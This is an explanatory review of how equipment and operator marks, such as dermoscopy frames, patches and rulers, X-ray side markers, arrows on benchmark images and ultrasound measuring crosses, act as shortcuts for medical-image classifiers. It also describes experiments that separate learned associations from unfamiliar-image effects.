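Miller and colleagues did not record dark corners, scale bars or ink, so we can't tell from their data whether these contributed to the 120 false alarms. A mark that raised every score equally can't alone explain the results, because it would have left the AUC high, as large dark corners did in Heidelberg. Marks on only some images could have lowered the AUC, and so could differences in the patients or lesions. Every lesion in the study had already worried an experienced doctor, which makes the benign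 ones harder to tell from melanoma than ordinary moles. The similar results in the two clinics don't rule out an effect of the equipment, because both used the same product.

Miller and colleagues suspect that the training images did not suit Australian patients. They compare their results with American and European studies of the same product, where sensitivity ranged from 81.6 to 97.1 percent. Those studies include the Heidelberg studies of ink and scale bars, which used selected lesions.

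In the 2025 Heidelberg comparison, Vollmer and colleagues cropped the close-ups to reduce skin markings and vignetting. This made these artifacts less likely to distort the results, but it also meant the study couldn't measure their effect in routine use. *The art of diagnosing rare skin tumors* (Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, gives some idea of how strongly the software's score influences doctors. On 200 images of rare tumours, the software had an AUC of only 0.634. When dermatologists saw its predictions, their average specificity fell from 65.1 to 64.0 percent and their sensitivity rose from 80.3 to 81.3 percent. So experienced readers changed few decisions on balance, and they might discount a high score if they noticed ink or a dark corner. Less experienced users may rely on the score more.

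*The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports a Dutch field test of another marketed product, a phone app approved in Europe, on 785 lesions from 372 patients. Overall sensitivity was 86.9 percent and specificity was 70.4 percent. The app scored 91.0 percent on iPhones and 83.0 percent on Android phones, presumably for sensitivity. The gap could come from the cameras, their image processing, or differences between the patients photographed with each type of phone.

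A larger recent comparison was designed to include the uneven image quality of routine practice. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert dermatologists outperform AI foundation models in real world skin cancer diagnosis*, it used 1,117 cases and tested research models, including an early convolutional network and a newer model called PanDerm. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports accuracy of 56.7 percent for the convolutional network, 72.2 percent for PanDerm and 74.2 percent for doctors with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience. Newer models may handle ordinary pictures better, but good overall results don't rule out a strong reaction to a particular mark, as the transformer's results in the 2025 frame test showed.

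Overall performance figures may not show an artifact's effect, even when the artifact is fairly common. In *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts*, Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl found that their research models' performance changed significantly only when at least 40 percent of the test images had added artifacts. A field study can avoid this problem by recording the artifacts in each image and reporting false alarms and missed cancers separately for images with and without them.

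The Heidelberg results can't be assumed to apply to other companies' software. Winkler and colleagues advise against scale bars in images meant for a classifier unless the developer has taken measures against their effect. Skin Analytics' *How to take good images* instead tells users to check that the scale markers and the "mm" sign are clearly visible. Both can be sound advice, because a scale that appears on every image, in training and in use, can't help a network predict the diagnosis. Whether this holds for the company's classifier, DERM, depends on its training images. The answer affects many patients. A company press release, *NHS England South East Rolls Out Skin Analytics' AI Skin Cancer Checks* (2026), announced in October that DERM would become available to a further 9 million people in England.

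## Whether the model learned the artifact or met an unfamiliar image

If adding a black frame raises a lesion's malignancy score, the frame caused the increase, but the test doesn't show why. The network may have learned from its training labels that framed lesions are often malignant. It may react to a dark border as it would to dark pigment, or give an unreliable score because its training data had no similar images. A thick frame can also hide part of the lesion. In the 2020 insertion test, the largest score changes were bigger than the later hand count of frames could justify, and any of the last three causes could account for the difference.

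A developer needs to know why the classifier fails before repairing it. Removing framed images from the training data, for example, prevents the network from learning an association with frames but also makes frames unfamiliar.

### A network trained without dark corners

Pewton and colleagues built a dataset of 6,126 images without dark corners for training and validation, and 4,124 images with dark corners for testing. Half of the images in each set were melanomas. They trained a convolutional network from scratch, so it could not have learned to associate dark corners with either diagnosis.

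| Share of the picture that is dark | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 484 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 24% (small) | 1,818 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 25 to 49% (medium) | 976 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 50% or more (large) | 846 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

When the dark corner was large, the network correctly classified only about 4 of the 423 non-melanoma lesions. It can't have learned to associate dark corners with melanoma from other black borders either. The published counts imply that the training and validation sets still contained 66 melanoma images with straight black bars, along with roughly 190 images of other lesions with bars. If the network learned anything from the bars, it should have been that melanoma is less likely when they are present.

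The network did poorly on the whole test set, however, with an AUC of 0.61 compared with 0.88 on the validation images. Dark corners can't explain most of that drop. Specificity was at least 0.64 on the validation images, given an accuracy of 0.82 and equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, but it was only 0.26 on test images where the dark corner covered less than 1 percent of the picture.

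The choice of test images may explain this result. Few non-melanoma images had dark corners, so the team added 1,493 from outside the balanced collection that supplied all the test melanomas. These made up 72 percent of the non-melanoma test images and may have come from different clinics or shown lesions that were harder to classify.

The drop in specificity from about 0.3 to 0.01 is a fairer estimate of the effect of large dark corners. The dark pixels seem to have caused the drop, because specificity rose to between 0.43 and 0.50 when the team painted over the large corners in the same images.

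Pewton and colleagues link the result to the dark brown or black colour of many melanomas. A network that has learned to associate dark areas with melanoma could react the same way to a dark border if its training never required it to distinguish borders from pigment. The experiment can't separate this explanation from a general failure on unfamiliar images, because a large dark corner is also new to the network.

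An auditor can't conclude from a highlighted frame in a heatmap that the network learned to associate frames with a diagnosis. For images with large dark corners, the average heatmap brightness was 147 in the dark region and 99 inside the lens circle, so the network's score depended heavily on a border that was absent from its training images.

The team also found that many dark corners are not completely black. When they increased the contrast, they saw faint patterns spreading outward from the edge of the lens circle, probably caused by the lights around the lens. The network may react to these patterns as well as to the darkness, but a solid black frame added for a test would not contain them.

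### Coloured patches beside benign lesions only

Nauta and colleagues' patch experiment gives much stronger evidence of a learned association, because the coloured patches in their ISIC images appeared only beside benign lesions. They trained a convolutional network on these images and then altered the test images. They painted artificial skin over the patches in benign images and pasted patches into 361 malignant images, leaving out those where a patch covered the lesion.

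They trained a second network after painting over every patch they had found in the training images. They counted a lesion as malignant if its score was above 0.4.

| Test | Trained with patches | Trained with patches painted over |
|---|---|---|
| Benign predictions switched by removing a patch | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Malignant-lesion predictions switched by adding a patch | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| Sensitivity before adding a patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
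| Sensitivity after adding a patch | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Adding a patch caused the network trained on patches to miss about 251 of the 320 cancers it had detected. Removing a patch from a benign image raised the malignancy score in 99.7 percent of cases, by an average of 0.27. The removal test is the clearer evidence, because the edited images look like the many patch-free images that the network saw in training. Painting over random areas of patch-free images usually changed the score little, and larger changes were more often decreases than increases. Damage from the painting is therefore unlikely to explain why scores rose when patches were removed.

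The second network should have had no patches to learn from, but adding one still switched a third of its predictions. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches were outside the range of images it was trained on. To check whether the patches hid useful information, they painted skin over the same areas instead. This did not cause the large drop, so something about the patches themselves must have lowered the scores.

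Unfamiliarity is a plausible cause, but the second network could also have learned a weaker version of the same association from any patches or coloured edges that remained after painting. The team had enlarged its masks before painting because they sometimes left the edge of a patch uncovered. Painted areas also appeared only in benign training images, so the second network may have learned to treat painted skin as a slight sign of a benign lesion. When the team painted random areas in patch-free test images, the second network's sensitivity fell from 86.8 to 79.3 percent, while the first network's fell from 90.2 to 87.0 percent.

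The difference between 69.5 and 33.5 percent is only a rough estimate of how much the learned association contributed. It does show that removing the artifact from the training images is not enough if the clinic's images still contain it.

### Testing the association without editing images

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues compare images that have the same diagnosis, without pasting in artifacts. If lesions with a patch still receive different scores from lesions without one, the prediction depends on the patch or on something that occurs with it.

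In the simplest version, the auditor subtracts the average for each diagnosis from both the artifact label and the score, then calculates how strongly the remainders correlate. The auditor then shuffles the values 1,000 times to see how large a correlation chance would produce. The original correlation is significant if it is larger than 99 percent of those from the shuffled values. With this approach, the team found that skin lesion classifiers used coloured patches, as well as the patient's age and skin colour.

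But the test can also detect an artifact that the network never learned to associate with a label. Pewton and colleagues trained a network on images without dark corners. Among lesions that were not melanomas, it still flagged 68 percent of those with small dark corners and 99 percent of those with large ones as melanoma.

The test can also pick up a hidden third factor. For one group of networks, the melanoma score depended significantly on the image's identification number, which the networks couldn't see. They were probably responding to something that varied with the number, such as the clinic or the camera.

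### What a network can learn when the lesion is hidden

An artifact can only become a learned shortcut if the training images contain information about the diagnosis outside the lesion. The hidden-lesion experiment in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* tested this on 2,594 ISIC images. The team blacked out the lesion, covered it with a plain box, or used a larger box that covered about 70 percent of the picture. They altered the training and test images in the same way, so each network had seen the same kind of black areas during training. Completely black images gave an AUC of 0.50, as expected.

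*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) repeated the experiment after replacing everything around the lesion with the average of the training images. The table compares the AUCs.

| Version of the lesion | Original background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Blacked out | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Covered by a box | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Covered by a box over about 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.598 |

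Even with the largest box, a network learned enough from the rest of the picture to reach an AUC of 0.711. A network trained on ISIC and tested on images from a dermoscopy atlas reached 0.715, so whatever it used was present in both datasets.

Some of this information comes from sources other than equipment. When every image has the same background, only the box should differ, yet the AUC was still 0.670 with the smaller box and 0.598 with the larger one. The box's size and position therefore probably carry information about the lesion, since even the large box grew when a lesion didn't fit inside it. The visible skin could also show signs of the patient's age, which is medically relevant.

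Bissoto and colleagues used their hand labels to look for the artifacts responsible, but each of the seven kinds correlated only modestly with malignancy. They suggest that networks may combine several weak clues, or use differences in equipment that people can't see. A network trained on complete images may not rely on these clues, since it can also learn from the lesion.

### Why adding rulers made lesions look benign

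For rulers, the association in the data and the result of the insertion test point in opposite directions. In the hand count of 4,001 images, rulers appeared on 29.3 percent of malignant images and 21.1 percent of benign ones, a ratio of 1.39. If a network used rulers exactly as much as these frequencies justify, adding one to an image would multiply the predicted odds of malignancy by about 1.55. The only predictions to switch would be those for lesions with scores between 0.39 and 0.5, and all would switch to malignant.

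Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues found mostly the opposite. Adding rulers switched 1.9 percent of DenseNet121's predictions, 2.3 percent of EfficientNet-B2's and 2.5 percent of the vision transformer's. Of these switches, 79, 97 and 93 percent, respectively, went from malignant to benign. They say that rulers are correlated with benign lesions, but their own counts contradict this. The class ratio is 1.36 in the older half of the labels and 1.42 in the newer half.

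The paper names only ISIC 2020 as training data, and rulers may be more common on benign lesions in that dataset, but the team probably trained on ISIC 2019 as well. In 2022, Mikołajczyk and colleagues did train on both and still found that rulers mostly switched predictions to benign. The table gives their average number of switches for each kind of mark, including two kinds of hair.

| Added mark | Class ratio | Switched from malignant to benign | Switched from benign to malignant |
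|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 4.40 | 24 | 104 |
| Ruler | 1.36 | 76 | 5 |
| Short hair | 1.13 | 67 | 10 |
| Dense hair | 0.45 | 90 | 19 |

Rulers, short hair and dense hair all mostly switched predictions to benign, even though dense hair was more common on benign lesions and rulers on malignant ones. All three consist of thin lines, which may have covered or broken up structures that the network uses as evidence of melanoma. Alternatively, the network may give lower scores to images that are hard for it to classify, because 86 percent of its training images were benign.

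The effect also depended on the ruler. The team tested five, which switched a mean of 81 predictions and a median of 29, so two of them must have caused at least 78 percent of the switches. These two may have crossed more lesions, or resembled a style of ruler that was more common on benign images. A class ratio for all rulers would hide an association with one style, just as a ratio for all frames hides the difference between round and straight ones.

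When Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues added rulers to training images of both classes with a probability of 0.5, DenseNet121 still switched 92 predictions, down from 142, and 91 percent of those switches were to benign. This fits the idea that the rulers hid part of the lesion, although the test rulers were also different from those used in training. The published results can't confirm that the rulers hid the lesion, because they don't separate rulers that crossed it from those beside it.

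### Comparisons that can separate the causes

A developer can investigate the cause by training the same network on four versions of one dataset. The starting images should have no frames and equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. The developer then adds artificial frames at different rates:

| Version | Malignant images with a frame | Benign images with a frame | Expected effect of a frame on the odds of malignancy |
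|---|---|---|---|
| No frames | 0% | 0% | Nothing learned |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% | None |
| More on malignant | 50% | 10% | Multiplied by 9 |
| More on benign | 10% | 50% | Divided by 9 |

The last column assumes that the network learns exactly the association in its training data. In the version with more frames on malignant images, adding a frame would raise a score from 0.1 to 0.5. In the version with more frames on benign images, it would lower the same score to about 0.01.

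If a frame also has an effect that doesn't depend on the labels, such as hiding part of the lesion, that effect should be similar in both of these versions. Let *a* be the factor from the learned association and *u* the factor from everything else. The two measured factors are then

*F*<sub>malignant</sub> = *u* × *a* and *F*<sub>benign</sub> = *u* ÷ *a*

so that

*u* = √(*F*<sub>malignant</sub> × *F*<sub>benign</sub>) and *a* = √(*F*<sub>malignant</sub> ÷ *F*<sub>benign</sub>)

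Suppose adding a frame multiplies the odds by 18 in one version and by 0.22 in the other. Then *u* is about 2 and *a* about 9, so the network learned the association, and the frame also doubles the odds for some other reason. The calculation is approximate because the two effects may not simply multiply. Each version also needs several training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

The version trained without frames helps to show whether a frame affects the score because it is unfamiliar or because it resembles pigment. The developer separately tests a black frame and a bright blue one of the same shape and area. If only the black frame raises the score, its darkness is the likely reason. If both change the score by similar amounts, the network is probably reacting to the unfamiliar border or to the loss of visible skin.

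Testing a range of frame sizes adds evidence. Suppose the training frames covered up to 25 percent of the picture. If scores stay stable up to that size and then change sharply, the larger frames are probably unfamiliar to the network. If even a narrow frame has opposite effects in the two unbalanced versions, the network has learned an association.

Each result calls for a different repair:

| Result | Likely cause | Repair |
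|---|---|---|
| Frames raise scores in one unbalanced version and lower them in the other | Learned association | Make frames equally common with each diagnosis in the training data |
| Black and blue frames both change scores in the version without frames, but black frames have little effect in the balanced version | Unfamiliar image | Train on framed images of every diagnosis, or crop frames out of both training and clinic images |
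| Only black frames raise scores in the version without frames | Resemblance to dark pigment | Train on dark frames with every diagnosis, so that the network can learn to tell a border from a lesion |
| The change remains in the balanced version, but only when the frame touches the lesion | Hidden lesion | Take a new photograph, since training can't restore the missing part |

More than one of these causes can be present in the same network. Adding frames at random to training images of both classes can address the first three together, so an improvement after such training doesn't show which of them was responsible.

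Artificial frames may not affect the network as real ones do, so the developer should also test the association with unedited images. Bissoto and colleagues built "trap sets", in which artifacts go with one diagnosis in the training images and with the other in the test images. A network that relies on the association does badly on the test. Comparing it with a network trained on balanced artifacts helps show how much of the poor result comes from the association rather than from difficult images.

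An auditor usually can't retrain a finished product, but can test it with frames of different colours and sizes and ask the manufacturer how common frames were among the training images for each diagnosis. If the manufacturer doesn't provide that information, the cause may remain uncertain. The clinic can keep images with large frames out of the software while the manufacturer investigates.

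## Markers and overlays in X-ray, ultrasound and other medical images

Marks left by equipment and operators also affect models for X-ray and ultrasound images, in some tests more strongly than black frames affect skin classifiers. A side marker on an X-ray can reveal which hospital or scanner the image came from, and the disease may be much more common in images from that source. On an ultrasound image, the operator's measuring crosses can reveal the position of the structure the network is supposed to find.

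### Side markers and hospitals in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks that detect pneumonia work at new hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana images. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software for that hospital also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility.

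A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. Its AUC was lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, and it was 0.815 on images from Indiana. The combined AUC is higher because many of the pairs used to calculate it consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and the network can rank these correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

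To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 percent of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
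| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the same two hospitals and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The lowest, 0.641, has a 95 percent interval of 0.552 to 0.730.

A separate network identified the correct hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal side marker in the corner. But when Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, the network identified the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty in an average of 36 regions per image, so it could probably have recognised the hospital even with the marker covered. The count may overstate how widely the clues were spread, since deep layers of a network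 combine information from neighbouring regions. The team also didn't remove the markers and rerun the pneumonia network, so the study doesn't show how much the markers contributed to that network's scores.

Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent). Zech and colleagues later discovered, only by looking through the images by hand, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted brightness and distinctive text.

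### Swapping markers in COVID-19 detectors

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested the effect of side markers by moving them between images. Early in the pandemic, developers often took all their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and all their other X-rays from another. The team reproduced this by combining 408 COVID-19 images, mainly from scientific publications, with other X-rays from the NIH collection. Networks trained on these images did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

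The team swapped the side markers between one COVID-19 image and one image without the disease. The network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 in the first image, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 in the second, which multiplies them by about a million. A factor of a million would raise a score of 0.0001 to 0.99.

As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches the same size as the marker. Judging by the published significance values, no random patch lowered the first score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the second score more. The marker therefore affected the scores much more than most patches of its size did, but a single pair of images can't establish its average effect.

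The position of the patient's shoulders also affected the prediction. In the COVID-19 images, the shoulders tended to appear at the top edge, and moving them there in an image without COVID-19 multiplied the predicted odds of the disease by about 700. Shoulder position differed in the same way between sick and healthy patients in the Spanish data, so a network that used it could also do better there. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that both hospitals share.

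Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* covers the 2021 journal version of the study. By then the team had built and audited hundreds of models, because following the published instructions for a detector can produce many different networks. They found that changing the data affected the results considerably, while the network's design made little difference.

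### A scanner and its "R" marker in PadChest

A model that has learned from large collections of X-rays and reports can still enable a shortcut. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used one such model, MedCLIP, to diagnose pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and an enlarged heart in PadChest, a collection of images from a Spanish hospital. The images come from two manufacturers' scanners, and those from Imaging Dynamics scanners have an "R" marker in the corner.

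| Training images | Imaging Dynamics | Philips | Philips rate ÷ Imaging Dynamics rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34,683 | 34,439 | |
| With pneumothorax | 29 (0.08%) | 219 (0.64%) | 7.6 |
| With an enlarged heart | 3,034 (8.7%) | 3,190 (9.3%) | 1.06 |

Pneumothorax was about 7.6 times as frequent on the Philips scanner. The "R" marker is therefore evidence against pneumothorax in this dataset, but it has almost no association with an enlarged heart.

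MedCLIP's image network processes a picture in 16 blocks. Pedersen and colleagues left this network unchanged and trained 17 linear probes, one after each block and one at the end, each to make the diagnosis from the activity at that point. They then plotted each probe's confidence, measured as how far its scores were from 0.5.

The plots build on an experiment in which Boland and colleagues trained networks on images with artificial shortcuts. Noise spread over the whole image raised confidence in the early layers, while a small red square raised it in later ones. A jump in confidence in the early layers might therefore point to scanner noise, and a later jump to a marker. Boland and colleagues also proposed distillation at intermediate layers as a way to correct shortcut learning.

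For pneumothorax in PadChest, confidence jumped at the third block, which is consistent with the use of scanner noise. But the Imaging Dynamics and Philips images differ in both marker and noise, so a probe that used either could give the same scores. Confidence also rose for images from both scanners. Only four Imaging Dynamics test images showed pneumothorax, so the curve for that group is very uncertain. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the plots could not settle the question.

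The AUCs are better evidence that the scores depended on the scanner or on something associated with it. For pneumothorax, the final probe's AUC was 0.801 on Philips images and 0.852 on Imaging Dynamics images, but 0.875 on the two together. The combined AUC compares each image with pneumothorax to each image without it, and in nearly half of these pairs the first is from Philips and the second from Imaging Dynamics. To reach 0.875, the probe must have ranked at least 94 percent of those mixed pairs correctly, compared with 80 percent of pairs in which both images came from the Philips scanner.

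The heart results do not follow this pattern. Their combined AUC of 0.905 lies between the two scanners' separate AUCs of 0.893 and 0.917, as expected if the scanner did not help prediction. However, the Philips scanner may also have been used for sicker patients, and the probe could have responded to visible signs of their illness.

A developer could easily test whether the probe uses the marker by pasting the "R" onto Philips images and covering it on Imaging Dynamics images, then making the same changes with a meaningless patch of equal size. If only the changes to the "R" affect the scores, the probe uses the marker. If neither set of changes does, noise, image processing or differences between the patients are more likely causes.

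### Chest drains as a sign of treatment

Pedersen and colleagues also tested MedCLIP on pneumothorax in the NIH collection, where many patients already had a chest drain. The confidence curves for the different patient groups separated only from the thirteenth block onward, as Boland and colleagues had found for small, localised shortcuts. The AUC was 0.840 for images with a drain and 0.812 for those without. They cite an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that found a much larger gap with a different network, 0.940 with a drain and 0.770 without.

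A drain can't help rank patients who all have one, so a gap of 0.028 does not show that the probe made little use of drains. Comparing the scores of images with and without a drain within each diagnosis would be more informative.

The drain labels are also unreliable. People labelled drains in the pneumothorax images, but software labelled the rest and reported a drain in 46 percent of the test images without pneumothorax, which seems high. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images and found a visible drain in three labelled as having none. Such errors make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

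To test the classifier on untreated patients, a developer could start with the 973 pneumothorax images in the NIH test set that are labelled as showing no drain, but would first have to check those labels.

### Arrows and text in questions about medical images

Researchers often test multimodal models with multiple-choice questions about medical images. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked six such tests for clues in the images that could reveal the answer. Of 13,940 images, 5,645 contained leftover text, 4,970 had arrows, circles or other overlays, and 955 showed medical devices or materials. These counts don't show how often models used the clues.

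To measure the effect of arrows and similar hints, the team removed them from 200 images and ran each model ten times on both versions. They chose only hints that pointed to the relevant finding and weren't needed for the question, and they excluded measuring crosses. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Change in accuracy without the hint (points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −3.75 |
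| GPT-5.4-mini | −3.55 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −3.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.05 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.05 |

The largest loss equals seven or eight of the 200 questions. Some of it could come from the editing itself, and removing an unimportant detail of the same size would show how much. Model size does not explain why some models lost more than others, since the largest and smallest Qwen3.5 models in the table lost similar amounts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini differed widely.

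A model's explanations don't reliably show whether its accuracy depends on the hints. The MedGemma models used or mentioned the hints in 41 percent of their explanations, but their average accuracy was slightly higher without the hints. The GPT models used or mentioned them in only 19 percent, but their accuracy was an average of 1.18 points lower without them.

Text rarely gave away the answer. Wang and colleagues found that it revealed or strongly suggested the correct choice in 65 of 4,122 cases with visible text. They could directly repair only 15 of these, because many images contain labels that the question needs. Devices were a confirmed problem in 9 of 1,347 suspected cases. The team did not compare accuracy with and without the text or devices, so the effect of either on the models is unknown.

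The wording of the questions was a much bigger problem than the marks. Thirteen configurations of open models averaged 62.6 percent with the image and 54.0 percent without it. Removing every arrow would therefore not make these tests a good measure of how well models read images. The team also assembled 1,000 harder questions with fewer shortcuts. On these, accuracy without the image fell to 5.2 percent, which is below chance partly because the team had selected questions that models could not easily answer from the text.

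### What edited X-rays revealed about other diseases

A disease can also become a shortcut for another disease. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built an image editor that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. They edited X-rays with no recorded abnormality and compared the scores of four existing models before and after. Adding one disease changed the scores for all the other diseases they tested. In one model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

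Some of these increases may be correct, because the editor sometimes added more than the requested disease. Radiologists found an enlarged heart in 92 percent of the images to which it had added fluid in the lungs, and in 35 to 50 percent of those with other findings. This can explain a higher score for an enlarged heart, but it doesn't justify a higher hernia score. The editor may also leave traces that people can't see. Running normal images through it without adding a disease would help measure their effect.

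Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on both real and edited images, which largely removed these unwanted increases. On data from two familiar collections, its AUC was 3 to 19 percent higher than a comparable model's trained only on real images, and in outside tests it improved for five of six diseases. But each edited image contained only one added disease, and the new model tended to score a second disease too low. RoentMod did not add side markers or other equipment marks, so the study can't show how models react to those, though it does show that models could still use other shortcuts if every marker were masked.

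### Measuring crosses and text in ultrasound

Four studies compared a network's performance on ultrasound images with and without measuring crosses or text, in different ways:

- Yao, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images*, trained a network to find lumps in the thyroid.
- Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, trained one to recognise the standard views of a fetus that doctors use to estimate its weight.
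- Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, trained one to outline fetal organs and the mother's cervix.
- Christiansen, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ultrasound image analysis using deep neural networks*, combined three networks to distinguish benign from malignant ovarian tumours.

| Study | Measure | With marks | Without marks | Same images in both tests |
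|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Mean average precision | 99.5% | 27.5% | Yes |
| Mikolaj and colleagues | Accuracy | 97.0% | 85.6% | No |
| Lin and colleagues, fetal head | Dice | 77.0% | 70.9% | Yes |
| Christiansen and colleagues | Sensitivity | 88.8% | 89.6% | No |
| Christiansen and colleagues | Specificity | 79.1% | 82.4% | No |

The thyroid result is the clearest. All 1,791 training images had marks. The team collected 668 test images without marks, and clinicians then added marks to copies of them, so no software had to reconstruct hidden tissue. The team measured mean average precision, which is high when a detector finds the nodules and raises few false alarms. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 30 percent of the area the two covered together. The network had evidently learned to find the crosses at the nodule's edges. When the team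 removed the marks from the training images by inpainting, mean average precision on the unmarked test images rose to 89.6 percent, so the nodules themselves were recognisable.

The first network would have looked almost perfect in a test that used only marked images. It would fail in practice, where it would have to find nodules before an operator had measured them.

In the fetal study, the text and the arrangement of the crosses differ between views, so a classifier can use them to identify the view. But part of the 11.4-point difference in accuracy could come from image quality, because operators mark the images they have chosen to measure. Head views with marks had an average quality score of 3.8 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for those without. Removing marks from the training images raised accuracy on the same unmarked test images from 85.6 to as much as 93.8 percent. This suggests that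 about 8 of the 11.4 points were due to the marks, while poorer image quality may account for the rest.

Adding some unmarked images to the training data helped much less. When 23 percent of the training images had no marks, accuracy on unmarked images was 87.4 percent. Removing marks barely changed accuracy on images from another country, which was 80.5 percent before and at most 80.8 percent after. Those images had no marks, so other differences must have limited accuracy. They included earlier stages of pregnancy and probably a different mix of views.

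Lin and colleagues showed that marks can also affect segmentation, in which a network outlines a structure instead of naming it. Dice measures how well two outlines overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared area ÷ (area of the first outline + area of the second outline)

Replacing the marks with inpainted tissue reduced the Dice score by 6.1 points for the head, 4.5 for the cervix, 3.2 for the abdomen and 2.0 for the thigh bone. Inpainting could have caused some of this drop by damaging the picture, so the team also analysed 110 video recordings of real examinations in which the operator froze the picture and then added text and crosses. The tissue in a frozen picture doesn't change, so the network's outline shouldn't either. But the average overlap between its first and last outlines ranged from 82.4 percent for the cervix to 94.8 percent for the abdomen. For a network trained on images without marks,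 it ranged from 95.4 to 98.5 percent.

Christiansen and colleagues found no detectable effect of measuring crosses on the networks' scores for ovarian tumours. Crosses appeared on about 80 percent of both the benign and the malignant images, so they carried little information about the diagnosis. They also show where a tumour is, which is of limited use in judging malignancy. However, the images with and without crosses showed different tumours, so the comparison could have missed a small effect.

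### Masking corners, borders and scanner noise

A side marker in the corner of a chest X-ray usually lies outside the lungs, so developers can cover the same area in every image without losing much. Text outside the cone-shaped ultrasound picture is just as easy to remove. Mikolaj and colleagues blacked out everything beyond the cone. Measuring crosses are harder to remove because they lie on the anatomy and their position varies. The team could find them by their yellow colour, but other machines may use different colours and shapes.

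*BUSClean* (2024), a program for preparing breast ultrasound images, detected 96.7 percent of the images with measuring crosses in its developers' data. Without adjustment, it detected only 43.3 percent in BUSI, a widely used public collection. A cleaning step that relied on it would therefore leave more than half of the marked BUSI images unchanged.

Borders can't always be cropped without losing anatomy. A retinal photograph shows the retina up to the edge of a round field, so a crop that removes the whole black border also removes some of the retina. On chest X-rays, the edge may contain the shoulders, whose position affected the COVID-19 detectors.

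A network can learn to use the edge of an image even when the image has no visible border. Many convolutional networks add zeros around the image so that their filters can reach the outermost pixels. Lin and colleagues trained such a network to outline skin lesions on ISIC images, where the lesion was usually near the centre. The added zeros let the network recognise pixels near the edge, which almost always belonged to the background. When they cut the images into quarters so that lesions touched the edge, the network often failed to outline the lesions there. Training on randomly chosen quarters largely solved the problem.

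Scanner noise and image processing affect the whole picture, including the anatomy, so developers can't remove them by masking part of the image. They can instead collect enough images with and without the disease from each scanner, then compare the classifier's scores between scanners for images with the same diagnosis. PadChest has enough images to do this for an enlarged heart, with more than 3,000 positive training images from each scanner, but it has only 29 for pneumothorax from Imaging Dynamics.

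## Removing the artifact or retraining the model with it

A developer whose classifier reacts to black frames can remove the frames from the images or retrain the classifier to ignore them. Removal may cut off part of the lesion or introduce a new artifact. Retraining nearly eliminated the reaction in two of three networks, but another experiment suggests that it can make a network miss melanomas. A few methods change the training procedure instead of the images.

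### Excluding and cropping images

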